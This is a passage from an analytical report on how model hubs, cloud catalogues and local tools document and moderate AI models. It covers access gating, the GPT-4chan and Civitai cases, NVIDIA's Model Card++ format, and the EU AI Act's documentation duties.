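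  I have read the limitations section: checkbox
```

Gating restricts a model's files but not its card. For example, anyone can read Google's card for MedGemma without accepting the terms required to download the model. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so each person in a company who downloads the model has to accept the terms.

According to Meta's *Hugging Face* page, users who want access to its Llama models must fill in their details, accept the licence and wait for Meta to review the request, which can take a few days. Owners can refuse requests. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* (hallowheart), a user whose request for another Meta model had failed described a non-commercial robotics project and asked whether Meta needed more information. Manual approval can therefore keep out legitimate researchers, and it takes up the owner's time.

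Automatic approval gives access to anyone who requests it. Gorwa and Veale found that hubs did not verify the contact details people gave, and suggested that such a gate could be "friction theatre" more than a real barrier to abuse. Someone planning to misuse a model can give a throwaway email address.

### The not-for-all-audiences tag

Either the owner or staff can add the `not-for-all-audiences` tag, which puts a click-through notice in front of the card.

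The tag puts a warning in front of the card, and nothing in Hugging Face's instructions suggests that it restricts downloads. A gate does nearly the reverse, leaving the card open and restricting the files. The tag suits a page with explicit images or offensive examples because it warns people before they see them, but it is a poor safety warning because it gives no reason. It could apply to a model that writes erotic fiction or one that produces racist abuse, and people have to read the card to find out which.

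| Measure | Who can apply it | What happens to the card | What happens to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warning in the card | Owner | Public | Public |
| Not-for-all-audiences tag | Owner or staff | Behind a message | No documented restriction |
| Gate with automatic approval | Owner | Public | Available after the user accepts |
| Gate with manual approval | Owner | Public | Available if the owner approves |
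| Disabled access | Staff | Can stay public | Unavailable |
| Removal of the repository | Owner or staff | Gone | Gone |

### Terms that users accept and text they can skip

People who load a model through code may never open its page, and those who do open it may not scroll down to the limitations. A gate reaches both groups because they have to accept the request before they can get the files. It is the only feature of the hub that guarantees downloaders a chance to see a particular sentence.

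Chae and colleagues explain that US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them. An acceptable use policy is more likely to bind users who have actively agreed to it. Only about a fifth of the most downloaded models refer to such a policy, and many models have permissive licences that conflict with any limits on use. A gate gives the model's owner evidence that a particular account agreed to the policy, but the owner still has no easy way to see what that person does with the model.

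A click does not show that the user read or understood the notice. Gates also tend to present licence terms that protect the developer and to omit limitations that would help the user. Owners could include both, as in the example above, but users who see a long notice on every model will probably learn to click through without reading.

The notice also does not automatically carry over to fine-tunes of the model. Someone who downloads one sees the notice only if the fine-tune's owner also sets up a gate. Warnings in a model card can also be lost, as the derivatives of MedGemma showed, but a developer who copies the card at least copies its warnings.

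### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face hurriedly introduced gating in June 2022 because of a model called GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, had made it by fine-tuning the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a notoriously racist board on the website 4chan. He used the model to run bots that posted more than 30,000 messages on the board, and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

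The model had a card that included caveats about the dataset, according to The Gradient's *GPT-4chan Lessons*. The card also reported that GPT-4chan "significantly" outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, as quoted in *AI trained on 4chan becomes hate*. The Gradient called the difference slight. Both descriptions can be right if the card meant statistical significance. But a reader who knew only the TruthfulQA score could conclude that a model trained on /pol/ was unusually honest.

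The argument took place in *Decision to Post*, a thread KCramer started on the model's discussion tab. A medical doctor and safety researcher proposed borrowing an approach from medical research, where applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they receive sensitive data. Kilcher replied that critics should point to a concrete harm that was possible only with his model, and not with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

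Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that the company did not support the experiment but had decided to keep the model on two conditions. The card and the video had to warn clearly about the problems with the model and with /pol/, and the widget for trying the model on its page had to be disabled. He argued for keeping it because researchers could test what such data does to a model, the TruthfulQA result exposed a weakness in the benchmark, and the model might help people study parts of the web that other models already train on.

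Gorwa and Veale interpret this as a demand for more warnings, but Delangue's wording could equally mean that the existing ones were good enough. Either way, Hugging Face treated the card as one reason to keep hosting the model.

Other users reasonably objected that the widget was a minor risk, since it produced one reply at a time, while anyone who downloaded the model could generate thousands of abusive messages. A warning that a model produces hate speech helps people who want to avoid hate speech, but it also advertises the model to harassers. One commenter wrote that the only warning the model needed was that it was "extremely based", internet slang for admirably provocative.

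Hugging Face then released the gating feature it had been developing and turned it on for GPT-4chan, but soon blocked downloads completely. According to Gorwa and Veale, its staff explained that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research. Scanalyst's *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan* reproduces the banner stating that access "has been disabled" and referring to people who deliberately use the model to generate harmful content.

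Hugging Face left the card up and added a section on potential harms. This was sensible, because people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times and could still look up what was wrong with it. But Hugging Face couldn't control the copies. One user in KCramer's thread had put the model on the Internet Archive and all the other files on GitHub. If those files included README.md, the model and its documentation were now on two different websites.

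Hugging Face does not seem to forbid training on 4chan in itself. In early 2025 it was hosting a newer model, v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, with an MIT licence and a README.md of about 1.6 kilobytes, or perhaps 250 words. The model's training data left out /pol/, so it is not a direct successor, and it is unclear whether staff ever reviewed it.

### Civitai and models of real people

Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, went online in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Many of its models are small add-ons that make an image generator reproduce a style, a character or a person. By late 2023, Civitai's rules allowed models of real people but banned images of them in any "mature or suggestive context", and the standard for clothing was a conservative high school dress code.

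Civitai's rules depended heavily on what uploaders disclosed. Gorwa and Veale explain that a human reviewed new images from a model only if the uploader had marked the model as representing a real person or a minor. Uploaders could avoid review by not marking the model, so the rules gave people making abusive models a reason to document them badly. Some also used coded terms to hide a model's purpose. Civitai also let users offer a "bounty" for a model of a specific person.

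In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban all models of real people. 404 Media had been reporting on pornography made with Civitai's models since 2023, but this had not led to such a ban. Its article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the change to pressure from payment processors. Gorwa and Veale had suggested earlier that people could put pressure on badly run hubs by cutting off their income.

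Civitai gave the original uploaders a short grace period before removing the models. Other users organised on Discord, a chat service, to download as many as they could and re-upload them to Hugging Face, which ended up hosting about 5,000.

When someone uploads a copy of a model, the description is not carried over automatically. The uploader has to paste in the original text, and may well prefer to leave out a person's name. On Hugging Face, the uploader also owns the new page, so the original creator can only propose changes to the card. The person whose face the model reproduces has even less control, and has to find the model before they can complain.

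The case differs from GPT-4chan in several ways:

| | GPT-4chan (2022) | Models of real people (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | One | About 5,000 |
| Who uploaded them | The author, who defended the model publicly | Users organising an archive |
| Main people at risk | Targets of automated abuse | The people the models depict |
| Hugging Face's policy at the time | None for this situation | Restrictions on non-consensual sexual content and violations of privacy |
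| Where copies went | GitHub and the Internet Archive | From Civitai to Hugging Face |

In 2022 senior staff spent days discussing a single model, which they could hardly do for each of 5,000 models. The 2025 case also exposed a gap in the rules. A model that draws somebody's face is not itself sexual content, but users can make it produce some on their own computers. The June 2023 policy restricted anything published without the explicit consent of "the people represented", which seems to cover such a model. ConductAtlas' extracts from the current policy mention consent only in relation to sexual content, though they are not the complete list.

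A better model card would have helped very little in the second case. Safety documentation mainly protects people who use a model or are affected by someone's careless use of it, and it does not protect a woman whose former partner is deliberately making fake pornography of her.

eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that Hugging Face says it removes models that break its policies. It adds that there have been reports of users uploading models that can generate non-consensual material.

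### Why models are hard to moderate

Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs have a harder job than social media companies because a model is both content and a tool. It can contain content, since some models reproduce parts of their training data, including private or illegal material, and staff may not discover this by looking at the files. As a tool, it can do things its developer never planned. Moderators could judge a tool in three ways:

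- By its intended use, which they can learn from the card or infer from the title and description. This is the cheapest method.
- By actual misuse, which requires them to monitor what happens outside the hub or to assess other people's evidence.
- By its potential uses, which requires them to predict what people could do with it.

The first method uses the model card as evidence in a moderation decision. GitHub, where people also publish models, already does this in part. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists a project's README and other documentation among the things GitHub may consider when judging whether the project breaks the rules.

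Developers have an incentive to leave model cards blank, because openly describing a dangerous ability gives moderators a reason to restrict the model. Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs could scan cards for certain keywords, but a scanner might flag a careful warning about hate speech and miss a model made to produce it. Hubs could reduce the problem by counting honest warnings in the developer's favour and reviewing undocumented models more strictly.

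Licences are another part of the documentation that can lead to a removal. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Staff cited the licence of the software the developer had built on, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face at first published only a redacted version of the takedown request, and later said the rightsholder had made it. A second model, whose name referred to Winnie the Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi, disappeared without any published request.

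Gorwa and Veale argue that Hugging Face should not enforce whatever terms developers write, and should at least limit itself to an approved list of licences. This seems right, since political satire is lawful in many countries and few people who fine-tune a model will have read the licence of every component. The two repositories and their discussion pages disappeared, so they have no page like GPT-4chan's where visitors can learn what happened.

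Gorwa and Veale's main proposal is an "evidence pack", a standard form for reporting a model. It would set out what a complainant must show, such as a repeatable test that makes the model reproduce private data, or proof that someone has misused the model elsewhere. Different complaints would need different forms. Evidence packs would save staff time and reduce vague accusations, but a victim of abuse may not be able to run technical tests, so the form for those complaints would have to be much simpler. An accepted pack could also supply text for the model card, though Gorwa and Veale do not propose this.

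### Whether hubs should be stricter

One objection to stricter rules is that staff cannot check every model. The figures from Rao and colleagues for July 2024 and from Mojica-Hanke and colleagues for September 2026 give a rough idea of the workload:

(3,030,698 − 765,973) ÷ 26 months × 12 ≈ 1.05 million new models a year

1.05 million × 10 minutes ≈ 175,000 hours

That is about 87 full-time reviewers, or $13 million a year at the $150,000 per person assumed earlier. Hugging Face could probably afford that, but in ten minutes a reviewer can only read the card and look at the files, not find out what the model can do.

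Reviewing only models that people use would be much cheaper. About 3.3% of the models in Erfan and colleagues' study had more than 100 downloads. If new models reach that level at the same rate, staff would have about 35,000 to review each year, and around 17 people could spend an hour on each. This would be a good use of money for general risks, such as a popular medical model with no stated limitations. It would miss most models of private individuals, which can do harm with a single download. For those, a hub needs to give victims a quick way to complain and be willing to remove the model before investigating.

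The other objection, for which there is fairly strong evidence, is that publishers will move elsewhere. Civitai's users began downloading celebrity models in 2023, when they only suspected a ban, and later moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale also describe Shoggoth, a file-sharing network for models designed to prevent moderation, and note that Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on BitTorrent soon after Meta had made it available only to researchers. Models on such networks may have no card and nobody to handle complaints.

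But moving elsewhere is inconvenient. Civitai let users see sample images at a glance and find related models easily, and its users complained that Hugging Face did neither. A casual user may give up if they have to join a Discord group to find a file. A ban can therefore reduce harm even if every model survives somewhere, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

The strength of this objection depends on the model. If a model's main purpose is to harm people, such as by undressing them in photographs, a hub loses nothing of value by removing it, and losing the card hardly matters. If a model has many legitimate uses, removal may push it to a site with no warnings and inconvenience its legitimate users. In that case, it is usually better to add an access gate that states the model's main limitations and to ask for a better card.

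When a blocked model has already been copied by others, staff should normally leave its card online with a dated explanation, as they did for GPT-4chan. A page that names a victim of sexual abuse is an exception, and a short notice without the name would be enough there.

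## How documentation differs between hosting platforms

Hugging Face lets anyone upload a model and leaves the model card to the uploader. Other platforms choose the models they offer, and some write the model pages themselves. There is only weak evidence that a company that picks a few hundred models has better safety documentation than a hub with three million. The cloud companies publish more about checking models for malware than about checking documentation for missing limitations, and they often send readers back to the developer's own card.

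| Type of platform | How models get in | Who writes the page | What the platform checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hub (Hugging Face, Kaggle) | Anyone can upload | The uploader | The form of some metadata, but not the safety text |
| Cloud catalogue (Microsoft, Google, Amazon) | The company selects models or makes agreements with suppliers | The company or the supplier | Varies from a full internal review to a security scan |
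| NVIDIA's catalogue | NVIDIA selects models | NVIDIA, in a set format | Several internal teams shaped the format, mainly for NVIDIA's own models |

### Other open hubs

Kaggle, a Google-owned site best known for data science competitions, opened its model pages to ordinary users in 2024. Constellation Research's *Kaggle launches Kaggle Models* (2024) reported that uploaders had to document the framework, parameters and licence, while a model card was recommended but not required. Kaggle also planned to let people publish without a review.

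Kaggle's 2023 instruction page, *Model Metadata*, describes structured fields for the licence, framework, training data and model's origin. The whole model card goes into one free-text field, `description`. As on Hugging Face, there is no field for limitations or out-of-scope uses. The 2023 list of licences did not include any OpenRAIL licence, so developers could not use the licence field to record a prohibition on harmful uses.

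Kaggle gives each model a usability rating that shows the uploader which details are missing (Görner, 2024, *Publish your Keras models on Kaggle and Hugging Face*). Hugging Face could copy this feature, which directly rewards completeness. But if the rating follows the metadata fields, an uploader could get full marks without mentioning risks.

OpenCSG, a Chinese open hub less well known than Alibaba's ModelScope, stores model cards as README.md files with metadata at the top, as Hugging Face does. The suggested outline in OpenCSG's *Model Cards* is much shorter than Hugging Face's and has a single heading for risks and limitations, with a one-line instruction to describe them. A short outline is less daunting, but it gives novices little guidance on what to write.

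### Cloud catalogues

A cloud catalogue is a list of models that customers can run on a cloud company's computers. The customer may never download the files.

Microsoft directly sells some of the models in its catalogue, Foundry Models, and reviews these internally against its Responsible AI standards. Microsoft says the documentation for these models covers risks, mitigations and limitations. The "vast majority" of models in the catalogue come from partners and the community, and these are "typically validated by providers themselves". Hugging Face, for example, creates and maintains the listings in its own collection, so a customer who finds one of those models through Microsoft still relies on Hugging Face for the listing.

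Each model card on Microsoft's platform has tabs for details, benchmarks, existing deployments and the licence. Limitations have no tab of their own and go under "details" if they appear at all. Microsoft makes customers responsible for reading the cards and choosing a suitable model.

Microsoft also offers filters that detect hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. They are on by default for language models accessed through a Microsoft-run service, but customers can turn them off. Models from the Hugging Face collection run on dedicated machines, and customers have to add the filters themselves. Good warnings therefore matter most for these models, whose listings Microsoft does not maintain.

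Google Cloud describes security checks for its catalogue, Model Garden, but no check of the documentation. It scans models from featured partners to confirm that they are authentic. Hugging Face and its contractor scan models from the Hugging Face hub for malware, unsafe file types and leaked passwords or keys. Google blocks models that they judge unsafe but only labels suspicious ones, which customers can still run. These scans protect the customer's computers but cannot detect, for example, that a model gives bad medical advice.

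Google's *Explore a model card* lists usage, limitations and safety evaluation among the usual contents of a model card. This list describes common practice and is not a requirement for entering Model Garden.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a page called a "model card" for each model in Bedrock, its service for running models. These pages share one format and mostly cover how to connect to the model. In its card for GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model launched in July 2026, AWS praises the model's performance and price and links to OpenAI's own card for more about its development.

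AWS also runs JumpStart, a curated catalogue of several hundred models from other suppliers. According to AWS's *Model sources and license agreements*, users are responsible for reviewing each model's licence. In March 2026 AWS removed some models from JumpStart to concentrate on "high-quality, well-supported options". Customers already running a removed model could continue, but AWS told them to look up its licence on Hugging Face, so the catalogue now relies on an open hub for some of its licence records.

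### NVIDIA's extended model card

NVIDIA has gone furthest in fixing the sections of a card. Its format, Model Card++, dates from 2020 and consists of an overview, a standard statement about how NVIDIA develops models, and four "subcards". NVIDIA's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++* describes them as follows:

- Bias covers the steps NVIDIA took to reduce unwanted bias.
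- Explainability covers example applications, the intended users and how the model arrives at its output.
- Privacy covers the use of personal data.
- Safety and Security covers known risks and possible effects on safety.

The subcards also cover technical limitations and the origin of the training data. Each is a table of fixed questions with spaces for answers. The bias subcard, for instance, has a question about whether groups that the model could harm took part in its design and testing. Even an answer of "None" gives the reader more information than a card without the question. Fixed questions also make models easier to compare, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to do.

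NVIDIA's engineering, product, research, security and legal teams worked on the format, with advice from a consultant on algorithmic bias. NVIDIA also surveyed developers, of whom about 90% agreed that model cards were important and 70% would recommend them as they were. The developers most wanted information on performance and licensing, followed by ethical considerations.

NVIDIA says that, as part of its process for assessing risks from advanced AI, it stores the relevant data from each risk evaluation in its model cards. Someone has therefore done some risk evaluation before the card's author reaches the safety questions. On an open hub, nobody may have thought about the model's safety until the author reaches those questions.

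Answering so many questions takes time, so NVIDIA built a tool that, like the systems described earlier, uses a language model to draft the cards from a model's files. In NVIDIA's tests, the tool completed 91% of fields, and 76% of its answers were correct. Accuracy was higher for the overview alone, at about 80% or more for every model or group of models reported. The subcards, which contain most of the safety information, were therefore probably less accurate.

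NVIDIA repeated the test after deleting all the documentation and leaving only code and configuration files. The tool still completed 61% of fields, but accuracy fell to 28% of the fields that could be verified. NVIDIA says that the tool does not guess and reports "not found" when it is unsure. The figures make this hard to believe. Even if every blank counted as an error, the share of completed fields that were correct would be only about

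28 ÷ 61 ≈ 46%

assuming that the verifiable fields were typical. More than half of the answers would be wrong.

### One model on three platforms

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, in August 2025. It is available on all three platforms below, so their pages describe the same model from the same developer: OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* on Hugging Face, NVIDIA's *GPT-OSS-120B* in its own catalogue, and AWS's *gpt-oss-120b* in the Bedrock documentation.

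| | Hugging Face | NVIDIA | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | OpenAI | NVIDIA, partly with OpenAI's text | AWS |
| Intended use | Yes, briefly | Yes, in its own section | One line |
| Out-of-scope use | No section | No section | No |
| Limitations | No section | No section | No |
| Safety results | No | Yes, for eight categories | No |
| Link to OpenAI's full card | Yes | Yes | Yes |

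None of the pages has a section on limitations or out-of-scope uses. The closest is a statement on the Hugging Face and NVIDIA pages that the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) is not intended for end users. OpenAI also warns on Hugging Face that the model will not work properly without a particular prompt format.

Only NVIDIA's page has safety results, which come from tests of whether the model refuses requests for prohibited content, such as hate speech or advice on crime. The larger model scores between 0.967 and 1.000 in every category. NVIDIA does not say how many requests the tests used, and the table has no results on false statements or on attempts to trick the model into complying. OpenAI published no safety results on its own Hugging Face page, which had 4.6 million downloads in a month.

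But the page lacks the four subcards. NVIDIA says it did not develop the model, lists the collection of training, testing and evaluation data as "Undisclosed", and asks developers to make sure the model suits their industry. NVIDIA could have taken more information from OpenAI's card. The page also shows signs of hasty editing. It gives the number of active parameters as 5.1 billion in one place and 5.7 billion in another, and it still contains a bracketed template instruction to name "equivalent hardware preference".

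AWS describes the model as suitable for text generation, coding and reasoning, lists 15 regions where it is available, and gives sample code. The page doesn't help someone decide whether to use the model for legal advice, beyond showing where to look next.

All three pages link to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so readers can reach the missing information in one click. But none of the pages includes OpenAI's important warning that companies will sometimes need extra safeguards to match the protections it builds into its own products. That warning is meant for the people who pick the model from a cloud catalogue.

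The terms of use differ as well. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence on Hugging Face, and AWS links to that licence file. NVIDIA puts its own licence first and lists Apache 2.0 as additional information, probably because it distributes the model in its own software package. OpenAI's repository also contains a separate usage policy file of 201 bytes, or a couple of sentences, which none of the three pages mentions.

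### Ollama and other local tools

Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer, with its own library of models. OpenAI gives its users two commands:

```
ollama pull gpt-oss:120b
ollama run gpt-oss:120b
```

Ollama users can download a model with one command and start it with another. Pages in Ollama's library are short, and users who copy these commands from elsewhere don't need to open one. Users of LM Studio, a similar program, don't need to open a model's page either, nor do users of vLLM, which companies use to serve models and which downloads the files automatically.

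People who download directly from Hugging Face can still miss the documentation. OpenAI's suggested download command fetches only the `original` folder, which contains the parameters but not README.md, the licence or the usage policy.

Local tools could fix this with little effort by displaying the developer's main warnings the first time a model runs, which would help many users more than a better web page would.

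### Earlier comparisons

The main study to compare sources of documentation came out in 2023, before most of today's catalogues took their current form. In the paper that introduced DocML, Bhat and colleagues also examined 132 documents:

- 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face;
- 24 model cards from GitHub;
- 28 cards from companies, mostly for models that customers use through a paid service;
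- 30 GitHub README files that did not mention model cards, as a baseline.

Bhat and colleagues asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it described situations in which people should not use the model. Company cards scored highest on 11 questions and GitHub model cards on eight. Hugging Face cards were less likely to contain the information on most questions, and overall they were about as informative as the baseline. The researchers concluded that Hugging Face's decision to label every README a "model card" had not worked.

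Across all sources, 32% of the documents covered out-of-scope uses and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with ethical problems or gave measurements. On Hugging Face, only one card discussed ethics or bias.

The best example came from NVIDIA's catalogue. The card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, listed conditions in which the model might fail, all of which a user can act on: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and poor light.

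However, the comparison is unfair to Hugging Face. Bhat and colleagues found the company and GitHub cards by searching for the words "model card", so those samples include only developers who had decided to write one. The Hugging Face sample includes popular models whether or not their developers knew about model cards. Bhat and colleagues recognise that the better cards might reflect employers' requirements or the writers' motivation. They also did not count information in linked papers, which 44% of the Hugging Face cards relied on.

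A second study, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023), uses data only from Hugging Face, although it discusses "model stores" in general. In July 2022, 39.6% of the 55,280 models there had a card. In a random sample of 378 cards, only one (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats. About 31% had a heading for intended use with nothing under it.

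Oreamuno and colleagues' results for datasets are more relevant here, because they give some idea of what fixed sections achieve. All 321 dataset cards in the sample had the standard top-level headings, and the researchers took this to mean that Hugging Face enforced them. Yet only about 9% of the sections on considerations for using the data, which cover social impact and limitations, had any content. About two-thirds of the sections describing the dataset, which are easier to fill in, did.

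### Whether the platform makes the difference

Curated catalogues tend to hold fewer models, from larger developers. Google Cloud's *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* advertises more than 200 models, compared with three million on Hugging Face. Large developers have safety teams and lawyers, so they would probably write fuller model cards on any platform.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 80% of large developers and 10% of individuals write about limitations, whatever platform they use. If large developers publish 1% of the models on an open hub, the share of its cards that cover limitations is

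0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.7%

If they publish 90% of the models in a catalogue, the share there is

0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 10% = 73%

The catalogue looks almost seven times as good, although neither platform has had any effect on what developers write.

Microsoft advertises more than 11,000 models in its *Foundry Models* catalogue, a number that is this large partly because the catalogue includes models from Hugging Face. Microsoft is less likely to have read every model's card when it adds models this way, so "curated" can mean anything from a detailed review to an automatic import.

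Comparing the same model on several platforms removes most of the problem. The pages for gpt-oss-120b suggest that a catalogue can add safety results that the developer left off its hub page, or omit nearly everything. One famous model is too small a sample to show which is more common. A better study would compare the safety text on both pages for several hundred models that appear on Hugging Face and in Microsoft's catalogue. It could also test whether Microsoft's internal review improves documentation by looking separately at the models that Microsoft itself sells.

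NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so it may get to try its own documentation format on an open hub. I don't expect the format's questions alone to improve documentation much. They work best at NVIDIA, where specialist teams can find the answers, and few people who upload to the hub have such teams. NVIDIA itself dropped the subcards for a model it had not built.

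## Legal duties and the platform's part in them

The main law on model documentation is the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It makes the model's provider, not the hosting site, responsible for documentation. Most of the required information goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model. Most models on Hugging Face are probably too small, or too similar to their base model, for these duties to apply.

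### Who counts as the provider

A provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who uploads a model to a repository hosted by another company is still the provider, and the first upload to a public hub places the model on the market. The definition covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which probably leaves out many hobbyists.

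A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training dataset. A model can meet these criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them.

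Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The film-review classifier from earlier is nowhere near this. Suppose its developer trains Zephyr, which has about 7 billion parameters, once through 25,000 reviews of 300 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

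6 × (7 × 10^9) × 25,000 × 300 ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP

If the developer cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the Commission's threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. This training run used about 1/100,000 of that amount.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. Developers whose modifications do meet it have to document only what they changed. This spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it also means the Act's documentation duties hardly apply to derived models, which are the most likely to have lost the original developer's warnings.

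### What providers owe, and to whom

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page with the amended text of the law, lists four duties:

| Duty | Who receives the information | Do exempt open-source models have this duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Give information to developers who build the model into their own systems | Those developers | No |
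| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | No recipient specified | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template | The public | Yes |

Only the training summary has to be public, but a hub card would also be a convenient place for the information owed to other developers. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what that information must include, such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the origin of the training data. Hugging Face already has metadata fields for a few of these, and a developer could put the rest in the card's text.

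Annex XII has no item for bias, known risks or safety tests. Limitations are covered only by a broader requirement in Article 53 that the documentation give other developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Evaluation results go into the documentation for regulators. A provider could cover every item in Annex XII without including any warnings, although that would probably not satisfy the broader requirement.

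The European Commission (2025) has also published a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Its transparency chapter covers the same two sets of documentation, one for the AI Office and one for other developers.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models still began on schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *EU AI Act News* (2026).

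The postponed rules could give legal weight to statements of out-of-scope use. They apply to AI systems, such as a finished recruitment tool, and not to models themselves. Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Mayer Brown explains that under draft guidance from May 2026, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes the high-risk uses. Someone who releases a general-purpose application would then have a strong reason to write "not for recruitment", and could do so to avoid regulation without testing how the system treats job applicants.

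### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the table if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, the provider does not charge for this, and the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use are public.

The last condition matters most for model cards. The European Commission interprets it as requiring information about at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. A provider whose limitations section still contains the template's placeholder would therefore not qualify for the exemption, unless the limitations are public somewhere else. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a limitations section on a hub card. A provider who relies on the exemption must publish the model's limitations, while the provider of a closed model can give them privately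 to its customers.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They require documentation to be clear and detailed enough for people to use the model, but they don't explain how specifically it must describe a limitation, so it is unclear whether "may produce errors" would be enough.

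Some common practices on hubs could also cost a provider the exemption:

- A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify. Neither does one that requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users.
- A licence may prohibit particular dangerous uses, but the restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and must not single out groups of users unfairly.
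- Access gates are acceptable as a security measure. But the Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data are used strictly for the model's security. An owner who adds the email addresses from a gate to a marketing list could therefore lose the exemption.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers assume they are exempt because they publish on Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how many models have no card or no declared licence.

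### The largest models, and California's law

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must also test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also requires developers to disclose safety risks, but its threshold is higher than the EU's. Chae and colleagues give it as 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousand times the EU's usual threshold for a general-purpose model.

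Very few models on a hub are likely to be this large. By the same rule of thumb as before, a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This training compute is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but about a third of California's threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's.

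Such laws could still improve the documentation of a few models that many others derive from. This would help users of the derived models if they followed the link to the original. But a model like the MedGemma fine-tune for reading prescriptions would fall below both laws' thresholds for the largest models, even though it can do harm.

### How often developers mention the AI Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for references to the Act a month after fines became possible. The search covered about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and Spaces, more than a million discussions and over 70 million commits. The search terms included "AI Act", "AIA" and the law's official number. Two researchers labelled every match, agreeing on 96% and settling the rest together. They discarded many false matches, such as material in the Arosi language, whose code is "aia".

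Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) contained a relevant reference. Of these, 1,012 were model cards, or about one in every 2,000 model cards.

| What the card contained | Number of cards |
|---|---|
| A statement about compliance or responsibility | 1,129 |
| Material for learning about the Act | 137 |
| A tool or dataset for checking compliance | 116 |
| A claim that the Act does not apply | 9 |
| A report of a possible violation | 3 |

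(The 116 is the remainder after subtracting the other categories from the total.)

The statements were usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners wrote that their model complied, some classified it as high-risk, and others said that users were responsible for complying. The researchers conclude that these statements focus on who is responsible rather than how anyone complies. Readers therefore cannot check them. An owner also cannot stop being the provider just by telling users that they are responsible.

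The Act sets no compute threshold for a general-purpose model. The figure of 10^23 FLOP comes from the Commission's guidelines, but one of the owners who claimed that the Act did not apply attributed it to the Act itself. The owner may still have reached the right conclusion, since most models below that level are not general-purpose. But duties could still apply to a system built on the model because of how people use it.

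The Act came up in only 41 discussions. Fifteen of these reported alleged violations, but one user started ten of those. Other people reported that user as spam in three threads, and owners hid two. Of the other five reports, four concerned licences or copyright and one concerned a model's ethics. This doesn't suggest that users are policing safety documentation.

In another discussion, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said it had withdrawn versions 2.0 and 2.1 to tidy up its range of models and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. The law can therefore reduce the documentation available as well as add to it. If a developer takes down an old repository, its model card goes too, while copies and derived models stay online with links that no longer work. This is a drawback, although removing the repository may be better than leaving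 up a model that nobody maintains.

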